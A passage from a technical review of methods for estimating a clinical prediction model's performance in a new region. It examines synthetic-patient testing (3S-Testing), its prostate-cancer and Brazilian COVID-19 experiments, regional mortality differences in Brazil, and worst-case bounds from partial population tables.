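They also suggest running the method on statistics that are not split by outcome, to isolate the effect of population structure. In the example with four groups, matching only the overall obesity rate lowers the estimated accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, while matching the full table lowers it by 4.1. The difference in obesity rate therefore explains about a sixth of the fall, and the rest comes from the higher risk of death among patients with the same recorded characteristics.

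## Estimating performance with synthetic patients

Weighting can only reuse the source region's patients. If the target region has many patients over 90 and the source has 25, those 25 people largely determine the estimate. Generative models offer another way to use the same published figures. They learn from real records and can produce artificial ones that resemble them, so an analyst can make thousands of artificial patients with the target's mix of ages or illnesses and test the prediction model on them.

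Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues proposed one such method, 3S-Testing (synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023).

### From published figures to artificial patients

The analyst first trains a conditional generator on data from source patients with recorded outcomes, leaving out anyone the developers used to train the prediction model. Given some of the values in a patient's record, the generator can fill in the rest.

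Suppose 35% of people in the target region are obese, according to a published table. To make 10,000 artificial patients, the analyst marks 3,500 as obese and the rest as not obese. The generator then fills in each patient's age, blood pressure, other illnesses and outcome, following the patterns among obese and non-obese source patients. The analyst runs the prediction model on the artificial patients and compares its predictions with their generated outcomes.

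Write K for the characteristics whose distribution in the target is known, and U for everything else, including the outcome. The method assumes that

P_target(K, U) = P_target(K) × P_source(U | K)

The first factor comes from the target region and the second from the source. The equation holds only if everything unobserved has the same relationship to K in both regions. The shift between regions is called covariate shift if K contains every characteristic that the model uses, and label shift if K is the outcome alone. Van Breugel and colleagues exclude concept shift from their method's scope.

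When K is short, the assumption is stronger than covariate shift, which allows the rest of the case mix to change. If only the obesity rate is known, the assumption also requires obese patients in the target region to have the same mix of ages, illnesses and treatments as obese patients in the source region.

The assumption fails in the previous section's example with four groups, where obese and non-obese patients both die more often in the target than in the source. Given only the target's obesity rate, a perfect generator would produce a group in which 22% die, but the real death rate is 35%. The resulting estimate of accuracy would be no better than the estimate from weighting on obesity alone. Because K may include the outcome, an analyst with a table split by outcome could do better by drawing obesity and death together and letting the generator fill in the rest.

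The analyst also has to decide how to combine separate percentages. The simplest way is to draw each characteristic independently, but this loses any link between them in the source. If 30% of target patients are obese and 40% are over 65, independent draws put 12% in both groups, whatever the link in the source. If the source had an odds ratio of 3 between the two, entropy weighting would keep it and put about 18% in both groups.

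### Why artificial patients can give a steadier estimate

Synthetic patients could be more useful than the real ones the generator learned from, because the generator can use what it learns from all of them when it produces a rare kind of patient.

Suppose the source has 5,000 patients, of whom 25 are over 90, and the model's true accuracy for people over 90 is 80%. An estimate of that accuracy from the 25 patients has a standard error of 8 percentage points. A generator can learn from all 5,000 patients how low oxygen and kidney disease relate to death, and needs the 25 only to learn how people over 90 differ from the rest. If it learns these patterns roughly correctly, a large group of synthetic patients over 90 will give a less noisy estimate than the 25 real ones.

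The drawback is possible bias. If people over 90 differ in a way that cannot be detected from 25 patients, the generator will give them the pattern of younger patients. Producing a million artificial patients removes the randomness of the draw but not this bias. The loss model in the section on patient records involves the same tradeoff, since it also relies on a learned pattern where there are few real patients.

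Synthetic patients add no information about the target region. Two regions with the same published percentages get the same estimate, even if one treats its patients much better. With unlimited source patients and a perfect generator, 3S-Testing would give the same answer as weighting the source patients on the same characteristics.

Van Breugel and colleagues first tested the method on small subgroups of a single population. They used American census data to estimate how accurately a model predicts high income in groups defined by two characteristics. The estimates were off by an average of 11.9 percentage points with artificial records and 20.3 with the small real test set. Even the smaller error is too large for most purposes.

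The method can also serve as a stress test when nothing is known about the target. The analyst shifts one characteristic at a time and plots the model's accuracy. These estimates had an average error of 2.6 points on the census data.

For rejection sampling, it was 15.9 points. This method randomly keeps or discards real source patients until the remaining group matches the chosen distribution. To raise obesity from 20% to 35%, for example, it keeps every obese patient and about 46% of the others. It is equivalent to weighting in large samples but noisy when suitable patients are rare. The true accuracies in this test came from resampling a much larger set of real records under the same assumption, so the test compared how noisy the two methods are. It did not check whether real populations shift in this way.

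### From American to British cancer patients

In the test closest to real use, van Breugel and colleagues trained several models to predict death in men with prostate cancer, using American registry data, and estimated the models' accuracy on patients from a British database. Both sources record age, treatment, other illnesses, tumour stage and grade, and the level of PSA, a blood protein that is often raised in prostate cancer. They trained the generator on the American records and gave it only the distributions of one to four characteristics from the British data.

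Three of the competing methods had access to every British patient's record except the outcome. Two, average thresholded confidence and difference of confidences, use the model's confidence in its predictions, and the third reweights the source patients. The table gives the error in estimated accuracy, where 0.02 is two percentage points.

| Method | Average over models | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
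|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3S-Testing | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Source result | 0.258 | 0.211 | 0.346 | 0.170 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.180 | 0.094 | 0.373 | 0.014 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.201 | 0.161 | 0.223 | 0.116 |
| Reweighting with full records | 0.215 | 0.163 | 0.268 | 0.126 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.249 | 0.165 | 0.214 | 0.140 |

The averages differ slightly from those of the seven models for which van Breugel and colleagues print results, probably because they include an eighth model. Averaging only the seven gives 0.024 for 3S-Testing and 0.243 for the source result, and the order of the methods stays the same.

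Unlike the other methods, 3S-Testing also ranked the models in the order of their actual accuracy in Britain. A hospital choosing between models could use such a ranking even if the estimated accuracies were a few points off.

This is an impressive result, but the way the researchers selected patients limits what it shows. Only about 6% of the American patients died, so the researchers selected 10,000 who died and 10,000 who survived. They did the same in Britain, with 1,000 of each. An analyst waiting for outcomes in a new region could not select patients this way. The selection also made the death rate identical in the two countries, which removed one of the main ways real regions differ.

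The balancing also affects accuracy. If a model identifies 80% of the patients who die and 60% of those who survive, its accuracy is 70% in a group where half die but 61% in a population where 6% die. The test did not cover the AUC, calibration or the Brier score.

The random forest's accuracy in America also overestimated its accuracy in Britain by a surprising 35 points, far more than the usual changes between hospitals. The groups were balanced, so a coin toss would be right half the time. If the random forest still did better than that in Britain, its accuracy in America must have been about 85% or more.

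Rejection sampling did even worse for the random forest, although it should agree with 3S-Testing in large samples if both use the same British figures. The difference of about 0.36 seems unlikely to be due to chance alone.

One possible explanation is that some American test patients had also been among the training patients. Random forests can almost memorize their training patients, so this overlap would inflate the source result and any estimate that reuses those patients, but not an estimate from synthetic ones. Van Breugel and colleagues describe the source result as coming from a test set, which should rule out overlap. But if there was overlap, part of 3S-Testing's advantage was unrelated to geography.

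Van Breugel and colleagues suggest a different reason why the methods that had full records performed poorly. Those methods rely on a model's predicted probabilities, and this may work less well for the kinds of model often used with tables of patient data. The study did not include entropy weighting, which needs the same kind of published figures as 3S-Testing and would have been the most informative comparison.

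The estimates got closer to the real British accuracy as the generator received more characteristics. Van Breugel and colleagues count the result with only one characteristic as a failure. If only the British age distribution is known, the generator gives each artificial patient the tumour stage and PSA level of an American of the same age. If British men of that age tend to have more advanced cancers, perhaps because fewer of them have PSA tests, the artificial patients will be healthier than the real ones.

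They repeated the experiment on COVID-19 patients from southern and northern Brazil, where 3S-Testing again had the smallest average error.

### What the intervals measure

A single generator gives one estimate of performance and no indication of how far off it might be. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore train several generators on the same records, each from a different random starting point, and score the prediction model on the synthetic patients from each. Their interval for the model's performance is the average score plus or minus two standard deviations.

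Suppose five generators give accuracies of 0.73, 0.74, 0.75, 0.76 and 0.77. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.016, so the interval runs from 0.72 to 0.78.

Across five datasets and 20 random divisions of each, intervals from 5 or 10 generators were narrower than intervals from resampling the real test patients, and contained the true subgroup accuracy more often. But training ten generators takes ten times the computing of training one, so van Breugel and colleagues used a single generator in their other experiments, including the cancer and Brazilian ones. They therefore did not test how well the intervals work when a model moves to a new region.

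The intervals are probably too narrow in that case. An interval measures how much the generators disagree, but they all learn from the same source patients and make the same assumption about the target. If British patients have a higher risk than Americans with the same known characteristics, every generator will miss the difference, so they will agree on a wrong estimate and the interval will be narrow.

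### Very small and very large samples

When van Breugel and colleagues cut a subgroup to fewer than ten real people, the intervals became 0.1 to 0.2 wide. They advise collecting more data in that situation.

When real test data are plentiful, an imperfect generator can give worse estimates than the real data. In one version of the census experiment, the generator learned from the prediction model's own training records. For the largest racial group, 86% of the people, artificial records gave an accuracy estimate for one model that was off by 7.4 points, compared with 1.2 for the real test set. Artificial records were more accurate for two groups that each made up 1% of the people, with errors of 0.8 and 2.2 points, compared with 6.5 and 7.7 for real records.

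This limit mostly concerns subgroups. Even a large source sample may contain few patients of the kinds common in the target region. A generator may still produce such patients when the source has almost none, and its user would not get the warning that entropy weighting gives when it fails to match the target.

If the target population's records are available, an analyst can look directly for patients unlike those in the training data. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* uses a generative model called an autoencoder, which compresses each record and then reconstructs it, with larger errors for unfamiliar patients. The developers can train it once and use it on many hospitals' records without sharing their own patients' records.

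### Whether the artificial patients are realistic enough

The choice of generator can matter a great deal. Van Breugel and colleagues used CTGAN, which trains one neural network to produce records and another to tell them from real ones. They compared it with two other kinds of generator on the racial groups in the census data. For the largest group, the error in estimated accuracy was 0.3 points with CTGAN, 16 with the second generator and 26 with TVAE, a variational autoencoder. Even CTGAN, the best of the three, was off by 18 points for the second-largest group.

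In one comparison, generators whose records were closer to real ones on standard statistical measures gave better performance estimates. An analyst can calculate those measures from source data alone. But generators that differed only slightly on them could give very different estimates.

In *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) criticize 3S-Testing and similar methods for having no theoretical guarantee. They independently tested the basic idea with no shift between populations. They trained CTGAN on real records, measured eight models' error rates on the artificial records it generated, and compared these with the models' error rates on the same real records.

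On the census data, every estimate was within 0.027 of the true error rate. On the bank marketing data, the estimates were about twice as high as the true error rates (0.184 to 0.243, compared with 0.094 to 0.117). The generator was trained on all the records used to calculate the true error rates, so the estimates could easily be worse for a hospital with fewer records and a real shift.

The estimates also varied between experiments. For one of the models on the bank data, CTGAN's estimate of the error rate was 0.222 in one experiment and 0.121 in another with different training settings, while the true rate was 0.109. In the second experiment, TVAE gave the closest estimate for two of the three models tested, although it had been the worst generator in van Breugel and colleagues' comparison. There may be no generator that is best for every dataset.

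Hoang Thanh and colleagues also proved that the true error rate is at least the error rate on artificial records minus a penalty. The penalty measures how much the model's errors differ between artificial and real records with similar characteristics, so a better generator gives a tighter bound. Their method searches for the artificial records that make this lower bound as high as possible. On the bank data, the bound came within 0.026 of the true error rate for every model. However, the method needs real records with outcomes (they used 500), and it gives only a lower bound, while a hospital would also want to know how high the error rate could be.

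Evidence on health records is more encouraging when the aim is to reproduce averages and associations. In *Can Synthetic Data Reproduce Real-World Findings in Epidemiology?*, Kapar, Günther and colleagues (2025) used artificial participants to repeat the analyses of six published studies. The original studies had between 262 and 113,527 participants and covered topics such as blood pressure, heart attacks and loneliness.

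Their generator, an adversarial random forest, first shuffles each column of the real data to make fake records in which the characteristics are unrelated. A random forest then learns to separate real records from fake ones, dividing people into ever smaller groups until it can no longer do so. Within each group the characteristics are roughly unrelated, so the generator can draw each one separately.

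Kapar and colleagues made 2,000 artificial versions of each dataset, and their results closely matched the original results in all six studies. In the study of heart attacks in younger people, the largest relative discrepancy was in the number of people with high blood pressure in a control group, which was only six in the original data. Quality improved when the generator had fewer characteristics to learn, which suggests training it only on the characteristics used in the prediction model and the published table.

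Other generators also do worse on rare groups. *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data* (2024) compared methods on hospital records and found that the best one matched the real data less closely in most subgroups of age, sex and ethnicity than overall. This matters when a model moves to a new region, because groups that are rare in the source region may be common in the target.

A generator's synthetic patients can also be good enough for training a model but not for testing one. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, compared four generators on predicting death and stays of more than three days, using the first 24 hours of intensive-care records from two American databases.

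The AUC on artificial patients was off by 0.13 to 0.19 with an older generator, but by only 0.003 to 0.014 with the best new one, which uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. With another diffusion generator, a model trained on artificial patients lost only 0.003 of AUC on real ones, but when a model trained on real patients was tested on artificial ones, the error was 0.019. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that generators tend to smooth away rare patterns. A model can adapt to the smoother data only during training.

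The study also looked at 32 groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. The best generator gave a more accurate AUC than a small real test set in 72% to 84% of the groups. For predicting death in one database, it reduced the average error from 0.142 to 0.081. However, the generator had learned from the same patients who supplied the reference AUCs, which favours the artificial data. The study also did not use one database to estimate performance in the other.

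Many of the same researchers later tried the idea on chest CT scans of people with and without COVID-19, in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026). They measured performance by the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The table shows the average error of the estimates relative to performance on a large set of real scans.

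| Size of the group in the small real test set | Artificial scans | Small real test set |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 image slices | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| 1,500 slices or more | 0.178 | 0.070 |

As in the census results, artificial data is better for small groups and worse for larger ones. The threshold of 1,500 slices corresponds to only about 15 patients, because the dataset has about 98 slices per patient. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the threshold will differ for other generators.

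The overall AUC was almost the same on artificial scans as on real ones (0.9985 and 0.9996), but precision (positive predictive value) was lower on artificial scans (0.964 and 0.990). Choosing the cutoff on separate real scans removed nearly half of the gap in the Matthews correlation. So a model can rank artificial patients correctly while its predicted risks are slightly too high or too low relative to a cutoff. Here too, much of the reference set came from the generator's training data, and the test involved no new region.

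A small number of real outcomes can correct some of these errors. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) combine a few human-labelled examples with many artificial ones labelled by AI, without biasing the performance estimate. For a hospital in a new region, the human-labelled examples would have to be local patients with known outcomes.

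## The test from southern to northern Brazil

Van Breugel and colleagues repeated their prostate cancer experiment on Brazilian patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 in early 2020. They trained models to predict death using patients from the south, estimated the models' accuracy in the north from a few percentages describing the northern patients, and compared the estimates with the models' actual accuracy there. For the cancer test they had selected equal numbers of patients who died and survived, but they describe no such selection here. If they didn't select patients this way, the Brazilian test is harder and more realistic, because the two regions had very different death rates.

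### The patients

The records come from SIVEP-Gripe, a Brazilian Ministry of Health registry of severe respiratory infections in public and private hospitals. Baqui, Bica and colleagues, in *Ethnic and regional variation in hospital mortality from COVID-19 in Brazil* (2020), began with 99,557 records, of which 19,940 had a positive PCR test. From these they dropped the 7,719 patients with no recorded ethnicity and those not admitted to hospital. That left 11,321 patients, diagnosed between 27 February and 4 May 2020.

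The study divided Brazil into two regions by income, education and health. The "Central-South" combines the official Central-West, Southeast and South regions and supplied 9,278 patients. The "North" combines the North and Northeast and supplied 2,043, or 18% of the total, although 36% of Brazilians live there.

About a third of the patients in each half were still in hospital or had no recorded outcome. The figures below are calculated from the published counts for the other patients. The last two columns give the share of each group who died.

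| | Share of Central-South patients | Share of North patients | Died, Central-South | Died, North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with a known outcome | 6,021 patients | 1,350 patients | 40.8% | 64.5% |
| Women | 42.0% | 41.1% | 39.6% | 60.7% |
| Men | 58.0% | 58.9% | 41.7% | 67.2% |
| Obesity | 4.4% | 4.3% | 51.1% | 77.6% |
| Chronic lung disease | 5.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 70.6% |
| Asthma | 4.1% | 2.6% | 35.2% | 37.1% |
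| Cardiovascular disease | 34.6% | 31.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 27.5% | 57.9% | 80.1% |
| Kidney disease | 5.3% | 5.1% | 72.8% | 81.2% |
| Neurological disease | 4.7% | 2.4% | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| Weakened immune system | 4.3% | 3.6% | 60.0% | 42.9% |
| Liver disease | 1.1% | 1.3% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| White (*branco*) | 68.2% | 16.7% | 38.0% | 60.4% |
| Mixed race (*pardo*) | 22.5% | 77.7% | 46.3% | 65.1% |

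Van Breugel and colleagues give sex, obesity and respiratory problems as examples of known differences between north and south. In these counts, the regions differ by one percentage point in the share of women, a tenth of a point in obesity and less than two points in lung disease. "Respiratory problems" may refer to symptoms such as breathlessness, which this table leaves out. The average age was 58 in the Central-South and 59 in the North. The large differences are in ethnicity and deaths.

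Ethnicity explains only a small part of the gap in deaths. If northern patients of each ethnic group had died at the Central-South rate for that group, about 45% would have died, not 64.5%. Age and recorded illness can't explain much of the rest, since both were so similar in the two regions. Northern patients died more often in every illness group except people with a weakened immune system, and the North had only 49 of those patients.

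Northern hospitals recorded seven of the nine illnesses less often than southern hospitals, although Baqui and colleagues describe illness as more common among northern patients. The percentages beside their counts are death rates among people with each illness, and these are higher in the North.

The records of illnesses and symptoms are doubtful, because the researchers took a blank entry to mean that the patient did not have the condition. If northern hospitals left more entries blank, some sick northern patients would be counted as healthy. Illness would then look rarer in the North than it was, and northerners recorded as healthy would seem to die unusually often.

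Later studies of the same registry suggest that the treatment of blanks greatly affects the recorded obesity rate. Portela, Martins and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 inpatient mortality in Brazil from 2020 to 2022*, count 8.4% of 1.6 million adult patients as obese. Guimarães, Pinheiro and colleagues (2022), in *Mortality Risk Factors for Coronavirus Infection in Hospitalized Adults in Brazil*, give 27.1% for the first seven months of 2021. Patients may have changed a little, but the difference is threefold, probably because the lower figure counts blanks as "no" and the higher one leaves them out. An analyst who applied a northern obesity rate from one of these papers to southern records that treat blanks as the other paper does would simulate a difference that did not exist.

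### What the experiment found

From the north, van Breugel and colleagues gave 3S-Testing only the prevalences of a few characteristics. Most characteristics in the data are yes-or-no, so they drew each one with a known northern prevalence at random, using that prevalence as its probability, and used the generator to fill in the rest.

The test covered eight kinds of model. A decision tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions. Bagging and random forests average many such trees, while AdaBoost and gradient boosting add up many small ones, each correcting the last. A nearest-neighbour model predicts from the most similar training patients. The other two were a neural network and a logistic regression. The table gives the absolute error in estimated accuracy. The last three methods in the table had access to every northern patient's record except the outcome.

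| Model | 3S-Testing | Source result | Rejection sampling | Average thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Reweighting with full records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.010 | 0.394 | 0.024 | 0.420 | 0.406 | 0.417 |
| Bagging | 0.096 | 0.389 | 0.178 | 0.295 | 0.265 | 0.364 |
| Random forest | 0.028 | 0.373 | 0.161 | 0.226 | 0.222 | 0.283 |
| Neural network | 0.178 | 0.228 | 0.295 | 0.033 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
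| Nearest neighbours | 0.010 | 0.177 | 0.050 | 0.399 | 0.119 | 0.056 |
| AdaBoost | 0.011 | 0.103 | 0.184 | 0.024 | 0.102 | 0.103 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.021 | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.054 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| Logistic regression | 0.011 | 0.052 | 0.114 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 0.014 |
| Published average | 0.045 | 0.226 | 0.142 | 0.190 | 0.163 | 0.178 |

For all eight models, 3S-Testing's estimate was closer to the actual performance in northern Brazil than the source result was, and for six of them it was also closer than all five alternatives. For the neural network, it was off by 18 points, while average thresholded confidence was off by only 3. A hospital can't know beforehand which of its models 3S-Testing will do badly on. For the logistic regression, the kind of model doctors are most likely to encounter, the difference of confidences method gave an almost exact estimate.

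Van Breugel and colleagues also plotted the average estimate against the number of northern characteristics supplied. The 3S-Testing estimates were closer to the real accuracy than the others throughout, and approached it as the number rose. This would be expected if the added characteristics really differed between the regions, because each one replaces a southern pattern with information about the north.

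Most of the characteristics in Baqui and colleagues' table hardly differed. If a model were ten points more accurate for women than for men, moving the share of women from 42.0% to 41.1% would change its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Any real improvement must have come from something that differed more, such as ethnicity or symptoms.

Drawing each characteristic separately may also have introduced an error that adding more characteristics does not fix. In the north, 27.5% of patients had diabetes and 31.1% had cardiovascular disease, so separate draws give both illnesses to 8.6% of the artificial patients. The real share was probably higher, in which case the artificial population had too few of the frailest patients.

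### The source result is suspiciously bad

The source errors range from 0.05 for a logistic regression to 0.39 for a decision tree. This spread would be strange if the move between regions caused the errors, since all the models faced the same change in patients.

We would expect this range if somebody scored the models on their own training patients, as may also have happened in the cancer test. A decision tree can keep splitting until it has memorized almost all of them, and bagging and random forests come close. A nearest-neighbour model memorizes in part, because each training patient is their own nearest neighbour. A logistic regression with 23 inputs and thousands of patients can hardly memorize anything.

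The decision tree's 39-point loss of accuracy is more believable if it was measured from the tree's accuracy on its own training patients. If that was nearly 100%, the tree's accuracy in the north was about 61%. If the loss was instead measured from its accuracy on new southern patients, the tree must have been right about 89% of them even if it did no better than a coin toss in the north. In *Comparing COVID-19 risk factors in Brazil using machine learning*, a later study of the same registry, Baqui, Marra and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of model on 184,889 patients, using 30 characteristics, and tested them on 46,223 others. The best, a gradient-boosting model, had an AUC of 0.813. At a cutoff where it correctly classified 80% of survivors, it identified 64.7% of deaths, which works out at an accuracy of 74%. A single tree trained on a few thousand patients would not have reached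 89% on people it had never seen.

The paper is unclear about whether the source result comes from a separate test set. It is supposed to, as in the cancer test, but the results table labels it "All (Source)", which might mean every southern patient, including those used for training. The appendix on experimental details gives the sizes of the training and test sets for the subgroup experiments, but not for this one.

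Resampling a pool of patients can't bring a tree's accuracy down to 61% if the tree is right about nearly all of them. But rejection sampling was off by only 0.024 for the decision tree, so the two methods seem to have used different patients. According to the appendix, the rejection samples came from test data.

The three methods with full records would also be less accurate, because each starts from the model's results on source patients. For the decision tree, all three have errors of about 0.41, almost the same as the source result.

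The fairest comparison uses logistic regression and the two kinds of boosting, the models least able to memorize. Across these three, the average error was 0.014 for 3S-Testing and 0.083 for the source result. The difference of confidences, average thresholded confidence and reweighting had errors between 0.044 and 0.050, and rejection sampling had an error of 0.143. The error of 3S-Testing is still clearly the lowest, but it is about 0.07 below that of the source result, rather than the 0.18 suggested by the published averages.

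Its remaining errors are also about as small as this test can measure. The North had at most 1,350 patients with known outcomes, and van Breugel and colleagues used only the largest "sub-regions" of north and south, which they don't name. With 1,350 patients and an accuracy near 65%, the accuracy measured in the North has a standard error of 1.3 points. With a different sample of northerners, an estimate now one point from the measured accuracy could easily turn out to be further off than one now three points away.

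### Why the estimates came so close

A method whose only data from the North were on sex, obesity and illness should have missed most of the difference between the regions, because they differed mostly in how often similar patients died.

A hypothetical but realistic example shows the size of the error from assuming that a model will be as accurate in the north as in the south. In Baqui and colleagues' 2021 tests, a logistic regression identified 56.2% of deaths at a cutoff where it correctly classified 80% of survivors. Suppose a southern model has those rates in both regions. In the south, where 40.8% of patients die, its accuracy is 0.408 × 56.2% + 0.592 × 80%, or about 70%. In the north, where 64.5% die, it is about 65%. The drop, 5.6 points before rounding, is close to the 5.2-point error that van Breugel and colleagues found when they used the logistic regression's southern accuracy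 as the estimate for the north.

A perfect generator trained on southern patients would produce artificial patients who resemble northern ones but have the risk of death of similar southern patients. Even if it were given the north's ethnic mix, about 45% of its artificial patients would die, and the estimated accuracy would be about 69%, which is more than 4 points too high. The published estimate for logistic regression was off by only 1 point.

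One possible explanation is that the northern death rate was among the facts supplied, which the method allows, although van Breugel and colleagues describe the known quantities as features and don't include death in their list of the 23 features for this dataset. Alternatively, the sub-regions they chose may have differed more than the two halves of the country, or some symptom they supplied may have been both much more common in the north and strongly linked to death. It is hard to be sure who was in each group, because the list has no entry for a patient's state and labels the five ethnic groups as regions.

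Two errors may also have cancelled. If the generator weakened the link between patients' characteristics and deaths, as may have happened with outcomes in Hoang Thanh and colleagues' bank records, the estimated accuracy would fall towards the lower accuracy found in the north, but for reasons unrelated to the north.

One can test this by giving the generator the southern percentages and checking whether it recovers the models' accuracy on unseen southern patients. Van Breugel and colleagues report good results from a similar check on other data, but not for this transfer.

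The neural network's result fits the idea that the method had no information about the northern death rate. Van Breugel and colleagues don't explain the large error, but the network could have labelled nearly everyone a survivor. Its accuracy would then be close to the survival rate, which was 59.2% in the Central-South and 35.5% in the North. The gap of 23.7 points is close to the network's source error of 22.8. The error of 17.8 for 3S-Testing would then mean that about 47% of its artificial patients died, near the 45% expected from ethnic mix alone. This is a guess, but it would explain why the same artificial patients gave a good estimate for some models and a poor one for this network, whose accuracy would depend more heavily on the death rate.

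### What accuracy leaves out

Van Breugel and colleagues report only accuracy for this transfer. Calibration would probably have been a much larger problem for a model trained in the South. Because northern patients had similar recorded characteristics to southern ones, the model's average predicted risk in the North would have been between 41% and 45%. But 64.5% of northern patients died, so the observed/expected ratio would have been between 1.4 and 1.6. A hospital using the predictions to plan intensive-care beds would have prepared for about 43 deaths per 100 patients and seen 64 or 65.

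Accuracy shows little of this. In the invented case above, it drops only from 70% to 65%, but a rule that predicts death for every northern patient is also right 64.5% of the time. Even with an exact estimate of the model's accuracy, the hospital might not know that the model's yes-or-no predictions were only about as accurate as that rule.

The AUC would not have revealed the problem either. The 2021 model by Baqui and colleagues had an AUC of 0.781 in the North, 0.800 in the Northeast and between 0.809 and 0.811 in the other three official regions. That model was trained on patients from all five regions and used each patient's state as an input, so these figures don't show how it would perform in unfamiliar hospitals. Still, the ranking of patients by risk seems to depend on much the same things everywhere, above all age, even though the level of risk does not.

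### How much riskier the north was

No table of northern characteristics could show the part of the difference caused by concept shift. Baqui and colleagues' 2020 study estimated a separate risk for each state after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and illness. Most northern states had a higher risk than most southern ones. But the risk in the state of Rio de Janeiro, in the Central-South, was among the highest in the country, comparable with Pernambuco and Amazonas in the North, so the "south" on which the models trained included states with different risks.

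After accounting for ethnicity as above, the odds of death in the early data were still about 2.2 times as high in the North as in the Central-South. A patient with a 40% risk in the Central-South would have had a risk of about 59% in the North. Some of this gap may be due to missing outcomes for a third of patients in the early data. The gap is smaller in later counts from the same registry, which all start in February 2020 and end at different dates.

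| Admissions up to | Died, Central-South | Died, North | Ratio of the odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2020 | 40.8% | 64.5% | 2.6 |
| 21 September 2020 | 34.3% | 48.9% | 1.8 |
| 10 May 2021 | 37.2% | 46.7% | 1.5 |
| December 2022 | 30.9% | 36.5% | 1.3 |

These ratios are unadjusted, and the studies selected patients in slightly different ways. The third row comes from *Social, Economic, and Regional Determinants of Mortality in Hospitalized Patients With COVID-19* (Rodrigues, Frizzera and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 840,201 patients. After adjustment for illness, sex, ethnicity, illiteracy, relative income and broad age bands, the odds of death were 1.37 times as high in the North as in the Central-South, compared with 1.48 before adjustment. These characteristics explained only about a fifth of the regional difference in log odds. At the adjusted ratio, a patient with a 40%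 risk of death in the Central-South would have a 48% risk in the North.

Other adjusted estimates are of a similar size, although they compare different regions. Guimarães and colleagues found that the death rate over time in 2021 was 1.37 times as high in the official North as in the South. Portela and colleagues found that the odds of death in the North were 1.18 times those in the Southeast, with a confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.37. The odds in the South were 0.70 times those in the Southeast, and they found no difference between the Northeast and the Southeast.

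Both studies adjusted for whether a patient needed a ventilator, and Portela and colleagues also adjusted for intensive care and the type of hospital. These adjustments are reasonable for comparing hospitals' performance, but they remove some of the difference that matters here. A model that predicts death from age, symptoms and illness does not account for the care a patient will receive, so the larger estimates are more relevant to it.

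Care did differ between the regions. In the early data, 53% of the northern patients who died had no recorded admission to intensive care, compared with 42% in the Central-South. *Factors associated with the lethality of patients hospitalized* reports that the official North had the fewest intensive-care beds and ventilators. According to Portela and colleagues, public hospitals in the national health service treated 79% of patients in the North, 60% in the Northeast, 32% in the Southeast and 23% in the South. Across the country, patients in these hospitals died more often than patients in private hospitals outside the service. In Baqui and colleagues' 2021 model, state of residence and hospital funding ranked above any individual illness as predictors of death, but neither is among van Breugel and colleagues' 23 features.

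The regional pattern also changed between studies. In the 2020 study, Sergipe, a small northeastern state, had one of the lower adjusted risks in the country. In *Regional heterogeneity of in-hospital mortality of COVID-19 in Brazil*, which also covers vaccinated patients, Sergipe's hazard ratio was 1.75, higher than those of Roraima (1.65) and Maranhão (1.57).

The first months of the pandemic were exceptional. Portela and colleagues compared each period with September to November 2020, separately for each region. Between February and May 2020, the adjusted odds of death were 2.29 times as high as in the comparison period in the North, 1.76 times as high in the Northeast and 1.11 times as high in the Southeast. In the South they were lower, at 0.73 times. The ratio of the odds in the North to those in the South was therefore about three times as large in the months covered by the experiment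 as in September to November.

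## How wrong an estimate can be when the target is only partly known

Each method so far turns a partial description of the target region into a single estimate of performance. But many populations fit the same published figures, and a model can do well in some and badly in others. An analyst can calculate the model's best and worst performance across these populations.

Suppose 60% of a region's patients are men and 30% are obese. These marginals do not show how many patients are obese men. Every obese patient could be a woman, since 40% of patients are women, or every one could be a man. Obese men could therefore make up anything from 0% to 30% of patients. If the model's accuracy is 0.60 for obese men and 0.85 for everybody else, then

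accuracy in the region = 0.85 − 0.25 × (share of obese men)

which lies between 0.775 and 0.85. If sex and obesity were unrelated, 18% of patients would be obese men and the accuracy would be 0.805, but the two percentages are no evidence for that.

The range is wide only if the effects of sex and obesity on accuracy are not additive. The departure from additivity is the accuracy for obese men, minus the accuracies for obese women and non-obese men, plus the accuracy for non-obese women, which here is 0.60 − 0.85 − 0.85 + 0.85 = −0.25. The width of the range is the size of this departure times the 30 percentage points over which the share of obese men can vary, or 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075.

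A full cross-tabulation of sex and obesity would also reduce the range to one value, and a partial one narrows it. Suppose half the patients are over 65, and the region publishes the cross-tabulation only for them. It shows that obese men over 65 are 10% of all patients, obese women over 65 are 5%, and men over 65 are 30%. The younger half must contain the remaining obese patients, who are 15% of all patients, and the remaining men, who are 30%. Younger obese men are therefore between 0% and 15% of all patients. The total share of obese men is between 10% and 25%, and the accuracy is between 0.788 and 0.825, a range half as wide as the original.

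### Searching every weighting that fits the table

With more characteristics, a computer has to find the range. In *Statistical Inference Under Constrained Selection Bias*, Cortes-Gomez, Dulce and colleagues (2023) compute the lowest and highest values of the quantity of interest across all sets of weights that reproduce the known target figures. If the source contains every kind of target patient, the true value lies between these two, and no narrower range is justified without more information.

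For an average such as the error rate or the Brier score, each search for the lowest or highest possible value is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly. Sensitivity is a ratio of two averages, and its searches can be rewritten as linear programs. The AUC is harder because it depends on products of weights, and a search that stops too early would give too narrow a range.

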